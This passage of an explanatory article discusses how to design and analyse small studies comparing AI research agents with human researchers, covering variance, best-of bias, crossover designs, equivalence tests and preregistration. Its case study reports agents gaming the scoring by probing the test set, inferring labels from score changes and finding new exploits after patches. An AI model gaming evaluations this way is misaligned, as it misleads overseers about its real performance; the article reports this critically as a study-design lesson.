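The standard error is the square root of 0.064, or 0.253. With eight tasks, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.365 rather than the usual 1.96, because eight differences give only a rough estimate of how much tasks vary. The interval therefore extends 0.598 either side of the average on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of 1.82. If the agent was twice as fast on average, the interval runs from 2 ÷ 1.82 to 2 × 1.82, or about 1.1 to 3.6 times as fast.

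| Tasks | Researchers per task | Runs per task | 95% interval for a twofold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 1.1 to 3.6 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 | 1.1 to 3.6 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 1.1 to 3.5 |
| 8 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.2 to 3.3 |
| 16 | 1 | 3 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| 16 | 2 | 6 | 1.4 to 2.9 |

Doubling the runs barely helps because variation between runs makes up only 5% of the total variance, while variation between tasks makes up 70%. The study in the fifth row has the same number of human attempts (16) and agent runs (48) as the study in the first row, but spreads them over twice as many tasks. This makes its interval clearly narrower, though it requires writing eight more tasks.

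Extra runs help more when results vary a lot from run to run. In Miller's example of pass-or-fail questions whose difficulty is evenly spread, attempting each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

A designer who cares about only these eight tasks can leave out the task variance, which narrows the interval to about 1.5 to 2.7. This is legitimate if a laboratory does the same eight jobs every month, but the narrower interval doesn't support a claim that agents are faster at research in general.

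The formula also assumes that different researchers attempt each task. Suppose the same two people do all eight tasks, and half of the human variance comes from some people being faster at everything. The total variance then nearly doubles, from 0.064 to 0.119, because giving the same two people more tasks doesn't make them more typical of researchers.

Agents have an equivalent problem, since most studies test a model in only one or two scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks and estimated how reliably each would rank agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model in a particular scaffold, scored at least 0.935. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841, and adding even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised these scores by at most 0.097. A head-to-head study with one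 scaffold should therefore name that scaffold in its conclusion and not attribute the result to the model alone.

Hardy and colleagues also found that, when the aim was to rank models across many kinds of work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. For a claim about machine-learning research in general, 16 tasks that all involve speeding up a training script are much weaker evidence than 16 varied ones.

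### Three wins out of three, and no failures at all

With only a handful of tasks, an analyst can count how many each side won. If both sides were equally likely to win each task, the agent would win three out of three with probability ½ × ½ × ½, or 0.125. This is the one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this good for the agent if neither side is better. It is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so three wins out of three are not statistically significant evidence that the agent is better.

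The agent would need to win five out of five (p = 0.031) or seven out of eight (p = 0.035). These p-values apply only if the designer decided in advance to test whether the agent is better, rather than whether either side is. Otherwise the p-values double, and the agent needs six out of six. This is an exact test because it calculates the probability directly, without approximations that work only for large samples. It ignores how large each win was, so it can miss an advantage that an analysis of the logarithms would detect.

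Small samples are just as weak at showing that an agent is reliable. If an agent never fails in n independent attempts, the highest failure rate still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this limit for small medical trials. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a common shortcut, 3 ÷ n, gives nearly the same answer for samples above about 30.

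| Attempts without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Shortcut (3 ÷ n) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

An agent that completes six runs without inventing a result could still invent one in more than a third of its runs. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 attempts with no invented results. If all 299 were on one task, they would show only that the agent is reliable on that task. The checks on logs and results files matter as much as the number of attempts, because a clean record means little if nobody looked hard for problems.

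### The best of two people against six runs

Many studies compare the best human attempt on each task with the agent's average, as TasteVal does, or with the agent's best. Both comparisons are biased, by an amount that can be calculated. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of two attempts averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of six averages 1.27.

Suppose researchers and agents are equally good, with a mean score of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 on both sides.

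| Comparison | Researchers | Agent | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average against average | 60.0 | 60.0 | Level |
| Best of two people against average run | 65.6 | 60.0 | Researchers ahead by 5.6 |
| Best of two people against best of six runs | 65.6 | 72.7 | Agent ahead by 7.0 |

More tasks won't remove this bias. They would only make the study more confident of the wrong answer.

To compare best results, an analyst can compare the best of two people with the best of two runs and still use all six runs. The analyst takes every possible pair of the six runs, notes the higher score in each pair, and averages those 15 scores. For runs that score 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 and 75, this gives 68.3, while the average of all six runs is 62.5 and the highest score is 75.

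Speed comparisons have the same bias. With the standard deviations in the worked example, an agent that is no faster than researchers would look about 1.25 times as fast if the study compared the fastest of six runs with the faster of two people.

Averages can mislead when one participant's score is very different from the others. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the example of a model that scores 70 on an exam while three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60, but it beats only one of the three people. A small study should therefore report every participant's score.

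### Pairing tasks and rotating researchers

The formula applies only if both sides attempt the same tasks. This paired design removes differences in task length from the comparison. Suppose the tasks' lengths have a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale, so that a fairly long task takes over seven times as long as a fairly short one. If the agent and the researchers each attempted a separate random set of eight tasks, the interval for a twofold advantage would run from about 0.6 to 6.7. That range includes 1, so the study couldn't show which side was faster.

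Pairing helps whenever both sides find the same tasks hard. If the two sides' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but his formula gives a half.)

A crossover design extends pairing by having each researcher work under more than one condition, such as with AI and without it. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025), 12 people carried out the same task, such as making tea, three times, once unaided, once with paper instructions and once with an AI guide. Because people learn from doing a task once, the study used all six possible orders and analysed first attempts separately from repeats.

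A researcher who repeated a task would remember the answer, so she needs a different task for each condition. For example, four researchers can each do the same four tasks, two with AI and two without, arranged so that every task is attempted twice with AI and twice without.

| Researcher | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | With AI | With AI | Without | Without |
| B | Without | Without | With AI | With AI |
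| C | With AI | Without | With AI | Without |
| D | Without | With AI | Without | With AI |

In this arrangement, a fast researcher or an easy task speeds up both conditions equally. Each person should do her tasks in a random order, since she may improve with practice or get tired. The agent can attempt all four tasks as often as the budget allows, as long as each run starts with no memory of the others.

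### Analysing the results

If every task has the same number of researchers and runs, the analysis can be simple. The analyst averages each side's log times on each task, subtracts one average from the other, and runs a paired t-test on the differences. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also recommends working with task averages, because pooling all the runs would treat them as independent.

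Real studies are rarely so tidy. One task may have three researchers and another only one, and some people may attempt several tasks. A mixed model can handle this by estimating each source of variation separately:

log time = average + side + task + (task × side) + researcher + leftover variation

The "side" term is the difference between agents and people that the study is meant to measure. The "task × side" term lets the agent's advantage vary from task to task, and it must be a random effect. An analyst who leaves it out assumes that the agent has the same advantage on every task, and will usually report an interval that is too narrow.

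No statistical model can make up for having few people. *Insights Generator* (2026) reports an experiment with two groups of six people, in which each person's work was tested three times, giving 36 scores. But 86% of the variance in scores within the groups was due to differences between people, so the 36 scores carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. The experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least 1.8 standard deviations, which would mean that the average member of one group outperformed 96% of the other. A further experiment with eight people in each group could reliably detect only a difference of at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the difference it observed was smaller, at 1.06.

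Another way to get an interval is to resample the data. A computer draws eight tasks at random from the study's eight, allowing repeats, then draws runs and researchers at random within each of those tasks. It calculates the speed advantage, repeats the process 1,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Resampling only the runs would ignore the differences between tasks, which are the largest source of uncertainty.

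Jaffe and Sherburn resampled tasks first and then runs, which was the right order. But each task's expert result is a single best attempt, so their intervals don't reflect the chance that other experts would have done better or worse. Resampling only eight tasks also tends to give intervals that are somewhat too narrow.

### Several dimensions of quality

A study that grades quality on six dimensions has six chances to find a difference that isn't there. If the agent and the researchers were equally good on all six, and the dimensions were independent, the chance of at least one false finding at the 0.05 level would be 26%. If the dimensions were related, the chance would be lower but still above 5%.

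Holm's procedure corrects for making several comparisons in one study. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies it to every comparison in a study. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With six tests, the smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ 6, the next below 0.05 ÷ 5, and so on, and the analyst stops at the first one that misses its threshold. Suppose the p-values are 0.004, 0.020, 0.030, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. The first is below 0.0083 and passes. The second isn't below 0.010, so the study has found a difference on only one dimension. Without the correction, the analyst would have reported differences on three, because three of the p-values are below 0.05.

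Reynolds recommends choosing one primary outcome before the study and using it to set the sample size. The other outcomes can then help interpret the result without determining it.

A claim such as "faster and at least as good in all six respects" needs no correction for multiple tests, but it is hard to establish because every test must pass. If the agent really is as good and each quality test has an 80% chance of showing it, six independent tests will all pass only 26% of the time. A study needs to be much larger, or test fewer dimensions, to support such a claim.

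### Showing that an agent is "as good as" a researcher

The primer *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that it is a mistake to conclude that two sides are equal because a study found no significant difference between them. The difference may not exist, or the study may have been too small to detect it. Researchers often make this mistake when a small study finds no significant difference in quality.

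The designer can instead test for equivalence, which requires setting an equivalence margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard method, which tests separately whether the difference is above the lower margin and whether it is below the upper one. The two sides count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margins.

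Suppose graders' scores put the agent 1 point behind the researchers, with a standard error of 4 points over eight tasks, and the equivalence margin is 5 points. The 90% interval runs from 8.6 points behind to 6.6 points ahead. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the study hasn't shown equivalence, because an agent that is 8 points worse could have produced the same data. If the difference stayed at 1 point, the study would need about 24 tasks to bring the interval inside the margin.

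Often only one of the margins matters. A laboratory that wants to save time only needs to know that the agent's work isn't much worse than a human researcher's, which is what a non-inferiority test checks. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compared people and models at working out whether "they" refers to one person or several, set a non-inferiority margin of two percentage points, on the grounds that smaller differences would be negligible for this kind of work but larger ones would affect later analyses. A study of research reports needs the same kind of justification for its margin, from the people who will use the reports.

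*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) proposes basing the margin on how much people differ among themselves, scaled by a fraction such as 0.5 or 0.8. This is appealing because small differences between competent researchers' work are already accepted. But the method depends on choosing the human group well. If the researchers' work varies widely because half of them don't know the field, the margin becomes so wide that a poor agent passes.

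Uncertainty in the human results also limits how strict an equivalence test can be. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) examines whether simulations with language models reproduce the effect of an intervention on groups of people. The human effect was 2.9 facts, with a standard error of 0.81. With that error, no number of simulations can establish equivalence within a margin smaller than 1.33 facts, which is nearly half of the effect. Head-to-head studies will often meet this limit because agent runs are cheap and researchers are expensive.

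Claims of equal speed have the same problem. In the worked example with eight tasks, even if the agent and the researchers took the same time on average, the study could show only that their speeds were within a factor of 1.6 of each other.

### Registering the analysis in advance

In a small study, an analyst has many ways to get the answer they hoped for. They could compare averages or best results, drop a task that went badly, or choose the dimension on which the agent did well. Any of these choices can be reasonable, so a reader can't tell afterwards which ones the analyst made because of the results. The designer can prevent this doubt by registering the analysis plan, task list and rubrics before any data exist.

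The plan should name:

- the unit of analysis
- the main measure of speed and the main measure of quality
- whether the study compares average or best results
- the equivalence margin, with the reason for it
- the rules for excluding people and runs
- the exact statistical test, preferably as code that already works on invented data.

A pilot can help to set the sample size. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) used one this way, then recruited a separate sample for the registered experiment. The plan should also allow for losses. Only 455 of that study's 600 participants passed all the checks, and at that rate a study of research skill that started with 24 researchers would finish with 18.

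A small pilot gives a poor estimate of how much results vary. If four pilot tasks have a standard deviation of 0.6, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.2. The designer should calculate the required sample size for several values in that range, and not rely on the most convenient one.

An analyst in a registered study can still report an unexpected finding, labelled as exploratory. For example, *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* states that one of its two studies is exploratory and that the team planned the human coding after unblinding.

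### Nine agents and two researchers

One of the best-known comparisons of agents with researchers has a huge difference in scores and a tiny sample. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker one. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(strong model's result − weak model's result) ÷ (result with correct labels − weak model's result)

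If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct labels, a new method that gets the strong model to 70% scores 0.5.

| | Researchers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Two of the study's authors | Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Work | Tuned four published methods | Proposed and tested methods of their own |
| Duration | 7 days | 5 days, or 800 agent-hours in total |
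| Best score on chat data | 0.23 | 0.97 |

The agents' work cost about $18,000. Each agent began with a different rough direction, such as reweighting the data, and could read the others' findings and code. The agents also started with the researchers' implementations of the published methods, so they benefited from the human work.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents "outperform human researchers". The agents did get a much better score on this problem under these conditions, but a general claim about researchers would rest on one task and one human result. The two authors produced a joint score, so we can't tell how much another pair's score would have differed. The nine agents don't count as nine independent observations either, because they shared their work, and 0.97 is the best score that any of them reached. In a test that counts wins and losses, this is one win in one comparison,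 which gives a p-value of 0.5.

The conditions also differed in ways that more data wouldn't fix. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If each researcher worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' time. A pair of specialists with the agents' freedom and 800 hours might have reached 0.3 or 0.9, and the study doesn't show which is more likely.

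The agents' score is also flawed because they could submit as many solutions as they liked and see how each one scored on the test data. Wen and colleagues admit that this turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents trained a model from many random starting points, kept whichever scored best and built on it. Others changed their answer to one question at a time and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the setup.

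The best evidence that the improvement was real comes from data the agents hadn't used. The team applied the two strongest methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The stronger method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human coding baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. Luck with random starting points on the chat data could hardly explain a score of 0.94 on mathematics.

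A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems was less successful, with an improvement of half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, the method tested had scored 0.78. A higher-scoring method might have done better, so the trial is weak evidence either way.

The study does show that, on a problem with a clear score, agents can find much better methods than two competent people found in a week of tuning. A second team of nine agents, which started without separate directions, still reached almost three times the human score, so the result doesn't depend on a single lucky team. This claim doesn't require a large sample of people, because it is about what agents can do, not how they compare with researchers in general. Anthropic says that the result doesn't make the models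 general-purpose alignment scientists and that the team deliberately chose a problem well suited to automation.

A general comparison of agents with researchers would require several such problems, several independent pairs of researchers on each, and the same starting code, feedback and freedom to invent for both sides. The team could also run separate groups of agents that don't share findings, and score every final method on data that neither side had used. Chen and colleagues' later study covered more problems and more researchers, but didn't give both sides equal feedback.

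### What case studies do well

One verified success can refute some claims, such as the claim that agents can't improve on published methods for weak-to-strong training. Failures are less decisive. By Carter and Woolson's formula, the two rejections in Kirgis and colleagues' study are still compatible with an acceptance rate of up to 78%.

A case study can show why an attempt failed, which an average over 100 runs often can't. Kirgis and colleagues found in their logs that across dozens of rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviews never recommended acceptance. Researchers who recorded only the final grades would have missed these warnings and might have recommended giving agents better reviewers.

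Reading the records can also uncover differences between people and agents that nobody thought to measure. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same training run, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. These observations come from a selection of transcripts, so they don't show how often models or experts behave this way. A larger study could find out by counting, for every run and every researcher, how many accepted improvements had been repeated first.

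Case studies are also a cheap way to find faults in a study's design. Wen and colleagues had not predicted how their agents would game the scoring, and the agents found new ways to do it after the team patched the environment. It is much better to find such faults with nine agents and one problem than after paying dozens of researchers to work on 16 problems.
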